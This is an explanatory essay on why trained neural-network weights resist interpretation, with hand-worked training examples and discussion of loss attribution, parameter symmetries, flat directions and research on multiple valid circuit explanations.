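# Why neural-network weights are hard to interpret

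## What is a weight, and how does training set it?

A weight, or parameter, is one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models and image classifiers. Engineers decide how many weights a network has and how they connect, but they do not pick the values. Training is an automatic procedure that starts with random values and changes them little by little until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of such a model can print them all, but would learn almost nothing from the printout about how the model arrives at an answer.

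Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure a trained network carries out, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They have had more success with the intermediate values a network computes than with the weights used to compute them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the field has made little progress on how parameters perform their computations. The reasons are largely mathematical, but following them takes little more than school mathematics.

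### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias, which also counts as a parameter), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With three inputs a₁, a₂ and a₃ the whole neuron is

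output = ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and the bias −0.1. The sum is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the output is also 0.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the sum falls to −0.5 and the output is zero. Small changes to any of the three weights now don't affect the output, because the sum stays negative. Bushnaq and colleagues cite inactive neurons like this as one reason a network appears not to use all its weights on every input.

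Without the nonlinearity, multiplying by one weight and then by another would be the same as multiplying once by their product, so a stack of many layers could do no more than a single layer.

Engineers arrange neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer's weights form a matrix, a table with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. The layer's calculation is a matrix multiplication followed by the nonlinearity. *Neural Networks*, a set of Oxford lecture slides (Kanari, 2025), describes a network for recognising handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 brightness values. These feed into a layer of 16 neurons, then another layer of 16, then ten outputs, one for each digit. The first matrix alone has 16 × 784 = 12,544 weights, and the whole network has about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current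 standards.

A neuron's activation is its value on a particular input. When the digit network is given a 3 and then an 8, its activations change but its 13,000 parameters do not. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), activations represent information, and weights read, transform and write it. Olah's informal June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a program's binary code and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Olah points out that a line of code such as y = x + 5 is clear as arithmetic but meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so its meaning depends on the meaning of both.

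Sometimes it is clear what both a neuron's inputs and its output mean. Kanari gives the example of a neuron that detects vertical lines, with weights chosen by hand: +1 for the pixels in a central column, −1 for the pixels next to it and 0 everywhere else. A bright column on a dark background produces a large sum, but a uniformly bright patch does not, because the negative weights cancel much of the positive contribution. A reader can say what each weight does because the inputs are pixels and a person decided in advance what the output should stand for.

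The weights between the two middle layers of a trained digit network offer no such help, because they connect 16 neurons to 16 others and nobody assigned a meaning to any of the 32. In *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) warn beginners not to imagine that a network comes with detectors for fur or claws. Training finds patterns in the data, and people may later recognise some of them, or none, as features. Kanari notes that the patterns in hidden layers (the layers between input and output) can look like noise even in a network that performs well.

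### The loss

Training needs a measure, called the loss, of how wrong the network is. The loss is a single number, usually an average over many examples. For a network that outputs a quantity, the simplest choice is the squared error, the square of the difference between the output and the correct answer.

Given a stretch of text, a language model produces a score, called a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss on a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. In this example, the loss is about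 0.41 if the first token came next and about 2.41 if the third did.

The average of this quantity over a body of text is the cross-entropy. *Some Information Theory* (McAllester, 2023) places it in the fundamental equation of deep learning. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. At a loss of 3 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 5 per cent. The related Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is the average of ln(p/q) under p, and it is zero only when the two agree. It is a convenient measure of how much a change to a network's weights shifts its predictions.

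The loss is a number that scores the network's performance. Donner and colleagues stress that training becomes possible when we treat the loss as a function of the weights, with the examples held constant. We can then ask how the loss would change if a particular weight were a little larger.

### One training step by hand

The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, with all the other weights held at their present values. The list of these slopes, one for each weight, is the gradient. Gradient descent subtracts from every weight its own slope multiplied by a small number, the step size or learning rate:

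new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

Training lowers the weight if the slope is positive and raises it if the slope is negative. Kanari notes that a small step size makes progress slow but stable, while a large one may make training diverge.

The smallest network that shows what matters has one input x and two weights in a row:

y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x).

Suppose x = 1, the target output is 1, and the starting weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. The middle neuron's activation is ReLU(0.5 × 1) = 0.5. The output is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the squared error is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

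Calculating the slopes starts with how the loss changes with the output. That rate is 2(y − 1) = −1, so a slightly larger output would lower the loss. The output is w₂ times the middle activation, so it rises by 0.5 for each unit of w₂, and the slope for w₂ is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The calculation for w₁ goes back one more stage. The output rises by w₂ = 1 for each unit of the middle activation, and the middle activation rises by x = 1 for each unit of w₁, since the ReLU is in its positive range. The slope for w₁ is therefore −1 × 1 × 1 = −1.

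With a step size of 0.1 the new weights are

w₁ = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6 and w₂ = 1 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1.05.

The output is now 0.6 × 1.05 = 0.63, and the loss is 0.37², about 0.137. A second step, with the slopes recalculated at the new weights, roughly halves the loss again.

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.678 |
| w₂ | 1 | 1.05 | 1.094 |
| Output | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.742 |
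| Loss | 0.25 | 0.137 | 0.067 |

It is worth writing the two slopes out in general form. As long as w₁x is positive, they are

slope for w₁ = 2(y − 1) · w₂ · x

slope for w₂ = 2(y − 1) · w₁ · x.

Each weight's slope depends on the other weight's value, both directly and through the output y. If w₂ had been 3 at the start, the output would have been 1.5, which is too high, and the slope for w₁ would have been +3. The same rule, applied to the same example, would then have lowered w₁ to 0.2 instead of raising it to 0.6. So the direction in which w₁ should move depends on the value of w₂. If w₁ had started at −0.5, the ReLU would have returned zero, both slopes would have been zero, and neither weight would have moved, even though the output would have been 0 when the target was 1. In a network with billions of weights, the slope for any one of them depends on many others.

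Working from the output back towards the input is called backpropagation. It is the chain rule from calculus, organised to avoid repeating work. For example, the factor 2(y − 1) appears in both slopes above but has to be calculated only once. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network to see the effect would take some 13,000 runs for a single step in the digit network. With backpropagation, as Donner and colleagues explain, finding the whole gradient takes an amount of computation comparable to computing the output once. They describe the earlier lack of an efficient method as a choke point for the entire field.

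Real training differs from the toy example mainly in scale. The weights start at random values. At each step, the program draws a small random batch of examples and averages their slopes, so every change to a weight is a compromise among many examples. Engineers also test the network on examples they kept out of training, because a network can fit its training examples closely and do worse on new ones. Neither the engineers nor the training program specifies a job for any individual weight. The program checks only the loss, which leaves much open about how the weights achieve it.

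### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks researchers now want to understand are transformers, the design behind modern language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that much of the later work follows. A transformer first uses an embedding matrix to convert each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Two kinds of layer alternate along it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits for the next token.

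Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads working in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix produces a vector from the stream at the current position, and the key matrix produces one at every position the head can draw on. The head multiplies the query with each key and applies softmax to get shares that add up to 1. The value matrix produces the content to be moved, the head averages that content according to the shares, and the output matrix converts the average into a vector the head can add to the stream. (Many texts call the shares "attention weights", but they are activations, which the model computes anew for every input.) The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is an ordinary layer of neurons with one matrix leading in and one leading out, and it handles each position separately. It typically has four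 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so with a stream of 1,000 dimensions, an MLP layer has 4,000 neurons and about 8 million weights.

### From how to what

Attempts to find out what weights do often involve ablation and pruning. Ablation removes a part of a network, for instance by setting it to zero, to see what changes. Pruning sets weights to zero permanently, usually to make the network smaller.

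Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every weight in it. With enough record-keeping, an engineer could also reconstruct the full history of any weight: its random starting value, every batch of examples, every slope and every step. That history would explain how the weight reached its exact value, but the engineer still couldn't say what the weight is for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The accompanying technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), opens by saying that researchers still understand very little about how neural networks work.

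Weights are hard to interpret partly because networks are so large, with each neuron in an ordinary network connected to thousands of others, and partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But a large operating system is also an enormous file of numbers, and Olah observes that reverse engineers often do come to understand such programs eventually. If we know exactly how training set each weight, why can we not say what it does?

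## Why does knowing the loss not tell us what each weight does?

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on every example have the same loss, even if their weights produce those outputs in different ways. For example, the network y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x), with x = 1 and a target of 1, has zero loss whenever its weights are positive and multiply to 1, so weights of 0.5 and 2 give the same loss as 1 and 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on safety problems, points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each learned.

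A similar ambiguity exists within a single network. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can each reproduce the network's behaviour on the same task to within a small error. A large network has so many subsets that some produce nearly the same output by coincidence, and a small difference in output doesn't change the answer if its score is well above the alternatives. The proof doesn't show how common such circuits are, but it does show that good performance on a task need not identify one set of parts as responsible.

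The gradient contains a separate slope for each weight, but a slope only predicts the effect of a small change. If we train the two-weight network until its output y is exactly 1, both slopes are zero, because both contain the factor 2(y − 1). Yet setting either weight to zero would raise the loss from 0 to 1. Suppose we also add a second input that is 0 in every example, like a corner pixel that is always black, and connect it to the middle neuron through a third weight, w₃. The slope for w₃ is also zero, but deleting w₃ would change nothing. In a large network the slopes rarely settle at exactly zero, but we still can't tell from a tiny slope at the end of training whether the network needs that weight.

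### Loss Change Allocation

If the final slopes are uninformative, the history of training may be more useful. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed Loss Change Allocation, which divides every change in the loss during training among the weights. Uber's companion post, *Introducing LCA* (2019), explains that they wanted such a method because one part of a network could be doing all the learning while another part was useless, and someone watching only the loss would never find out.

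At each training step, the share of a weight is its slope multiplied by its movement:

share of weight i = (slope of the loss for weight i) × (change in weight i).

Adding the shares of all the weights at one step gives approximately the change in the loss at that step. Adding one weight's shares over all the steps gives its total for all of training. Lan and colleagues call a weight "helping" if its share is negative, meaning that its movement lowered the loss, and "hurting" if its share is positive. The method calculates slopes over the entire training set, but each step is based on only one batch, so a weight can easily move in a direction that raises the loss over the full set.

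In the first step of the two-weight example, w₁ had a slope of −1 and moved by +0.1, so its share of the change in loss is −0.1. The slope for w₂ was −0.5 and it moved by +0.05, so its share is −0.025. This calculation attributes 80 per cent of the fall in loss to w₁ and 20 per cent to w₂. But the shares add up to −0.125, while the loss fell by only 0.113, from 0.25 to 0.137. The shares overestimate the fall because they use the slopes at the start of the step, and the slopes became shallower as the weights moved.

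This error is modest in the toy network and enormous in real ones. In the networks that Lan and colleagues trained, the simple formula overstated the total fall in the loss by 75 per cent in the best case and by more than 4,000 per cent in the worst. They therefore also calculated the slopes halfway through each step and at its end, and took an average in which the midpoint counts four times as much as either end (Simpson's rule). Where that was not accurate enough, they divided the step further. The remaining error over a whole training run was at most 0.27 per cent. For the toy network the correction happens to be exact:

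| | w₁ | w₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting slope × movement | −0.1 | −0.025 | −0.125 |
| Averaged slope × movement | −0.0892 | −0.0239 | −0.1131 |
| True change in the loss | | | −0.1131 |

The corrected shares are 79 and 21 per cent. These still depend on a convention, because the total change in the loss depends only on where the weights start and finish, while its division between them depends on the route they take. If w₁ had moved fully before w₂, their shares of the change would have been −0.0900 and −0.0231. In the opposite order, they would have been −0.0887 and −0.0244. Lan and colleagues sensibly use the route that training took, but part of the improvement comes from the two weights moving together and does not belong to either alone.

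They applied the method to small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). At a typical training step, 50 to 58 per cent of the weights that had any effect on the loss moved in a direction that lowered it, and the rest moved in a direction that raised it. For the photograph classifiers, the share that lowered the loss was never much above 51 per cent.

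Uber reports that in ResNet-20, a 20-layer photograph classifier, even the most consistent weights helped lower the loss at only 53 per cent of training steps, and the least consistent still did so at 48 per cent. No small group of weights was therefore reliably responsible for the improvement. A weight reversed direction about every seven steps, repeatedly crossing a low point in the loss. Most of the changes that lowered the loss were cancelled by changes that raised it, and the network improved because the total reduction was slightly larger.

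Some patterns appeared only when Lan and colleagues added up the shares by layer. In ten runs of ResNet-20, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss over training as a whole. The researchers suspected that the last layer's updates lagged behind changes elsewhere in the network. Their training procedure used momentum, which blends each update with earlier ones, so a typical update used information roughly nine steps old. When they shortened this delay for the last layer alone, that layer began to lower the loss, but its neighbours did worse. In a three-layer digit classifier, they found that all the layers tended to make their biggest gains on a given digit at the same step.

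Reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, liked the idea of a new instrument, but the less enthusiastic ones wanted comparisons with other approaches and results that engineers could use. The experiments covered only small vision networks because calculating slopes over an entire training set at every step takes a lot of computation.

### What a perfect ledger would leave out

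Loss Change Allocation estimates how much each weight's movement at each training step contributed to the change in the loss. Even if these estimates were perfectly accurate, they would not tell us each weight's role in the network. For example, when Lan and colleagues froze the last layer of a ResNet-20 at its random starting values, the network trained better. Weights that never move have a share of zero by definition, yet every prediction passes through the frozen layer, and the other layers had adapted to it. Freezing the first layer, whose movement had raised the loss overall, brought no improvement because the remaining layers then reduced the loss by less.

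A large entry in the ledger also reveals little about the computation. In the toy network, w₁ received 79 per cent of the credit. It scales the input before the ReLU, but we know that from the network's formula and could not have learned it from the 79 per cent figure. A weight in a digit classifier might lower the loss by helping to detect an edge or by cancelling another neuron's error. Either could receive the same credit, because the ledger measures credit only in units of loss.

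A more detailed breakdown of the loss can narrow the question. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) changed the earlier method by following the loss on each example separately and dividing it among directions (fixed combinations of many weights) instead of single weights. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They then grouped the digits of its answers by when the loss on them fell, to see whether any group corresponded to the skill of carrying a 1.

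When Kangaslahti and colleagues used the ordinary loss curves, carries made up only 51 per cent of the best group. Breaking down the changes in loss by single weights raised the figure to 79 per cent, and breaking them down by directions raised it to 97 per cent. So the skill was easier to detect in a combination of weights than in the weights one at a time. They caution that their directions, like single weights, may each mix several concepts. A direction that helps with carrying also doesn't show how the network carries, though it suggests where to start looking.

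Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, directly tested a method of this kind that divides a change in the loss among training texts as well as weights. The formula is exact, though they had to estimate part of the training procedure's internal state. They used it to study memorised passages in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

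The highest scores fell on weights in the embedding matrix, but setting those weights to zero degraded performance on other texts at the same rate as recall of the memorised passages. If the passages were stored there, zeroing the weights should have erased them and spared everything else. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the high scores in the embeddings were an artefact of training. When they left the embeddings alone and zeroed a very small set of high-scoring weights deeper in the model, the memorised passages disappeared and the loss on other texts changed by less than 0.1. They had to zero the weights to learn that the scores were misleading in the embeddings but a good guide deeper in the model.

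### Knowledge that may not compress

Perhaps no method of analysis will yield a short account of what the weights do. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) begins by contrasting a network's code with its weights. A programmer can define, in fewer than 100 lines of code, a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

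Lillicrap and Kording's explanation concerns compression, which means replacing a long description with a short one that does the same job. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, and no comparable set of rules exists for it, although people have tried for centuries to distil the game into books. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that the rules left out of any short list would still improve a player's game considerably.

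Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any network that deals with the ordinary world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. None of this follows from a general principle, so it has to be learned from experience, as do similar facts about tens of thousands of other kinds of object. A network that matches human performance must hold a great deal of such information in its weights. Since a meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description, they advise studying the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which are compact. Their advice is mainly for neuroscientists, whose subject is even harder.

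The argument is persuasive about complete descriptions. If a network's skill rests on a million unrelated facts, no page of prose will let a reader reproduce it. But people often understand systems without being able to summarise their contents. One sentence can explain how to look up a name in a telephone directory, even though the entries cannot be compressed. A network could likewise store many arbitrary facts and retrieve them with a few reused mechanisms.

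Eichin and colleagues found that in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head abolished recall of the memorised passages they had sampled. The passages had little in common, but the model apparently relied on the same head to recite them. The finding does not explain what the head computes, and they report it only for the smaller models.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, Lindsay (2020) doubts that the recipe of architecture, objective and learning rule is the most compact description of a network. She notes that only certain sets of weights work well, and that these may share properties nobody has yet identified. She cites a finding that up to 95 per cent of a model's weights could be predicted from the other 5 per cent. She also points out that the recipe omits the training data, which is its largest part. Her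 examples show redundancy in the weights, but compressing a network does not necessarily make it easier to interpret. Lillicrap and Kording had already pointed out that compressed image classifiers, with around 100,000 free parameters, were no easier for people to understand.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the most optimistic reply, comparing networks with living things. Biologists built disciplines to study cells, genes and brains instead of declaring them uninterpretable, and eventually learned enough to intervene in organisms and engineer them. The paper argues that researchers could fully reverse-engineer neural networks with a comparable effort, though it notes that most of the work so far had dealt with small or toy models. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks that is rich enough for programmers to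 write a good image classifier directly. They also suggest that researchers might look for a proof that no such understanding is possible.

### Predicting structure from the data

Lillicrap and Kording treat the learning process as the part we understand. If they are right, we might be able to predict from the objective and the data what structure training will produce. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging. They see complexity as the obstacle, since nothing about the process is hidden. They hope for a theory like the physics of gases, which describes temperature and pressure without following each molecule.

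Lillicrap and Kording rejected the comparison with a gas for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry a memory going back to birth. The weights of a trained network look more like brain cells than atoms in this way. Simon and colleagues do not claim otherwise, because they mainly aim to describe aggregate statistics and deliberately give up detail. Their theory could correctly predict something about a layer's weights as a whole without telling us what each weight does.

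Some of the predictions are nevertheless specific. Language models tend to represent the months of the year as points on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive this from the statistics of text in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear near each other depends only on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. A table of these frequencies can therefore be broken down into waves that repeat each year, and the two slowest, a sine and a cosine, give each month's coordinates on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove the connection for word embeddings, and their predictions match the representations in large language models. The geometry persists even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months together.

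*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the approach to musical chords, whose embeddings form the circle of fifths, and to celestial objects, whose embeddings lie on a globe. The theory applies only where the statistics have such a symmetry, which many families of words lack. Its theorems are about word embeddings, so applying them to a large language model's activations relies on an empirical assumption.

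*Patterning* (2026) works back from a desired structure to the training data. It estimates how changes in the mix of data would alter a network's internal structure, then uses those estimates to find the smallest change that should produce the desired one. In several demonstrations, the structure changed as predicted. But in some simple cases, the data and objective do not determine the structure. Networks that learn to multiply the elements of a mathematical group (a set of symmetries, such as the rotations of a solid) build their algorithm from a few standard components, though others would work equally well. According to *Math for AI safety*, which components a network uses varies with its random starting weights, and researchers still discover which ones only after training.

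A theory can correctly predict that the embeddings of the months form a circle without predicting any of the weights that encode it. Those weights are the coordinates of each month in the embedding matrix, and rotating the whole circle changes the coordinates but not the distances between months.

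## Can different weights compute the same function?

An engineer can rotate the circle of months in an embedding matrix and adjust the matrices that use it so that the weights change but the network's outputs stay exactly the same. A change to the weights that preserves the function for every possible input is called a symmetry. Because of symmetries, part of a weight's value is arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of common architectures.

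### Reordering and rescaling neurons

The order of the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't affect the function a network computes. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order in which the next layer adds up the same products. A layer of 16 neurons can be ordered in 16! ways, so the digit network, which has two such hidden layers, has (16!)², or about 4 × 10²⁶, equivalent versions. A weight's position in its matrix therefore means nothing by itself, and an entry-by-entry comparison of two trained networks usually compares the weights of unrelated neurons.

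ReLU neurons also allow a change of scale. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and get the same function. Here are three versions of the network y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x):

| w₁ | w₂ | Middle activation at x = 3 | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
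| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1000 | 0.003 | 3 | 0 |

The outputs agree for every other x too. Setting the 0.001 to zero makes the output zero for every input, just as setting the 1 in the top row to zero would, even though its small size might make it look safe to discard. A weight's size is therefore at best a rough guide to its importance. The slopes are no more reliable as a guide. For the same error, the slope for w₁ is a thousand times steeper in the bottom row than in the top row, because it is proportional to w₂.

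Other parts of a network have different symmetries. If a neuron uses tanh instead of ReLU, the only rescaling that preserves the network's function is flipping the signs of the neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. In a language model, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output of the final softmax, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. We can therefore add the same vector to every token's unembedding weights without changing the model's predictions.

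Mathematicians have proved that, under known conditions, reordering and sign changes are the only symmetries of tanh networks. ReLU networks can have other, hidden symmetries. For example, if a neuron is inactive on every input, its exact weights don't matter. According to Zhao and colleagues, experiments suggest that hidden symmetries are less likely in networks with wide layers and more likely in networks with many layers.

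### Query and key matrices

An attention head's weights can change in far more ways than a ReLU neuron's without changing the function, because no nonlinearity separates the query matrix from the key matrix. The head uses queries and keys only to compute their dot products. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have the dot product 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If every query (a, b) becomes (a + b, b) and every key (c, d) becomes (c, d − c), this query becomes (3, 2), this key becomes (3, −2), and their dot product is still 3 × 3 + 2 × (−2) = 5.

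This works for any invertible matrix M. If we multiply the query matrix by M and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of M, the two changes cancel:

(M W_Q)ᵀ (M⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for the value and output matrices, whose product also stays the same if we insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them. If a head's queries and keys have 128 coordinates, we can choose the 128² = 16,384 entries of M almost freely, and the value and output matrices allow another 16,384.

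In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates that the redundant share of the query and key weights is one half for a single head as wide as the residual stream, but only 1/(2H) when H heads split that width, or about 3 per cent for 16 heads. Even this small redundancy makes the individual entries arbitrary, because M mixes every row of the matrix with every other.

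Many current language models restrict this freedom through rotary position encoding. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair, at its own rate, by an angle that depends on the token's position. The product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Because there is now a rotation between the query and key matrices, M and its inverse transpose cancel only if M commutes with every such rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that this leaves one rotation and one change of scale for each pair, so a head with 128 coordinates has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The pairs can no longer mix, so it makes sense to ask what a particular pair does. The freedom between the value and output matrices remains.

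### Flat directions

A symmetry preserves the outputs for every possible input, but the loss depends only on the inputs in the data. Suppose the pixel attached to w₃, which was always black before, now has a brightness of 1 in one image out of 10,000. If w₂ is 1 and the network fits every example with w₃ = 0, changing w₃ to 0.5 causes a squared error of 0.25 on that image and raises the average loss by only 0.000025. The network now computes a different function with almost the same loss. Researchers call a change like this, which barely affects the loss, a move along a flat direction.

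Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to measure how many such directions there are. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted its main quantity to individual trained networks. Consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume they occupy, and the local learning coefficient λ describes how fast. Apart from a logarithmic factor,

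volume ≈ constant × ε^λ.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the volume shrinks like ε^½ and λ = ½. If the data constrain all d weights of a network in this way, λ = d/2. A direction along which the loss doesn't change adds nothing to λ, and one along which it rises like w⁴ adds ¼. In the two-weight network, the settings with zero loss lie along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so λ is ½ instead of 1, and making ε a hundred times smaller makes the volume only ten times smaller.

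*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the coefficient can differ between networks with similar training losses, so it contains information that the loss does not. Researchers estimate it by sampling weight settings around the trained one, and they have to choose how far away to sample. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a compromise in which the samples cover the whole minimum but don't reach neighbouring ones.

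However, λ is one number for a whole network. It indicates how tightly the data constrain the weights, but not what those weights compute. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explores whether such measurements could signal when and where a mechanism forms during training. One obstacle is that a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism to check the signal against.

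Regions of low loss can also stretch a long way. Zhao and colleagues credit two 2018 papers with discovering that curved paths of low loss connect networks trained separately from different starting points. Loss often rises along the straight line between two networks, even if they compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), using incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons reverses all four signs without changing the function. Halfway between the two versions, all four weights are zero, so the network always outputs zero.

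The loss barrier is how far the loss along the straight line between two networks' weights rises above a weighted average of the losses at its ends. Researchers can often lower it by first reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. Tran and colleagues designed a similar alignment for attention heads and found that whether the loss stayed low along the straight line depended heavily on the type of position encoding. Some of the apparent distance between trained networks therefore comes from how their weights are written down, such as the order of their neurons.

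### What training settles

Training favours some equivalent settings over others. Many engineers use weight decay, which in its simplest form adds a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For the three settings in the table above, the sums are 2, 4.25 and about 1,000,000, so weight decay pushes the network towards the first. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) associates the rescaling symmetry with this kind of balance, in which a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal overall size. In an attention head without rotary encoding, we can still rotate the queries and keys together without changing the penalty, because rotations preserve sums of squares. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the penalty either.

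Without weight decay, the trained weights still depend on their random starting values. If the steps are very small, plain gradient descent keeps w₁² − w₂² constant in the two-weight network. In the two training steps worked out earlier, this difference moved only from −0.75 to −0.74 while the loss fell by almost three-quarters. The data determined the product of the weights, and the starting values largely determined how that product was split between them.

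Whether training moves along a symmetry direction also depends on the optimiser. The loss has no slope along such a direction, so the gradient never points that way. Morrow notes that optimisers with momentum can still move along these directions, and confirms this in small experiments.

Adam, the optimiser used for many language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's slopes. If two weights have slopes of 3 and 0.1, Adam's first step moves both by the same distance. If we described the same two weights along axes turned by 45 degrees, the slopes would be about 2.2 and 2.05. Adam would then take equal steps along the turned axes, which together would move only the first weight. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either description. Adam therefore favours the axes in which the weights are written, which inside an MLP are the axes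 of individual neurons. ReLU also acts on each neuron separately. These are reasons to look at single neurons, but they don't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

### One network, several explanations

Even if we fix every weight, the explanation of what the network does may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that could describe each neuron's activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per sub-network, or more than 45,000 in total.

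They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that, when altered, behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings onto its neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of sub-network interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, which may be encouraging for models with many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

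A stricter test, which also requires a circuit to predict what happens when neurons are switched off, can remove some of this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either neuron alone reproduces this behaviour, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie. But if A alone were the mechanism, switching it off would always produce 0, whereas in the real network the output still matches the input because of B. The circuit containing only B fails in the same way when B is switched off. Only the circuit containing both neurons predicts the output correctly in both cases.

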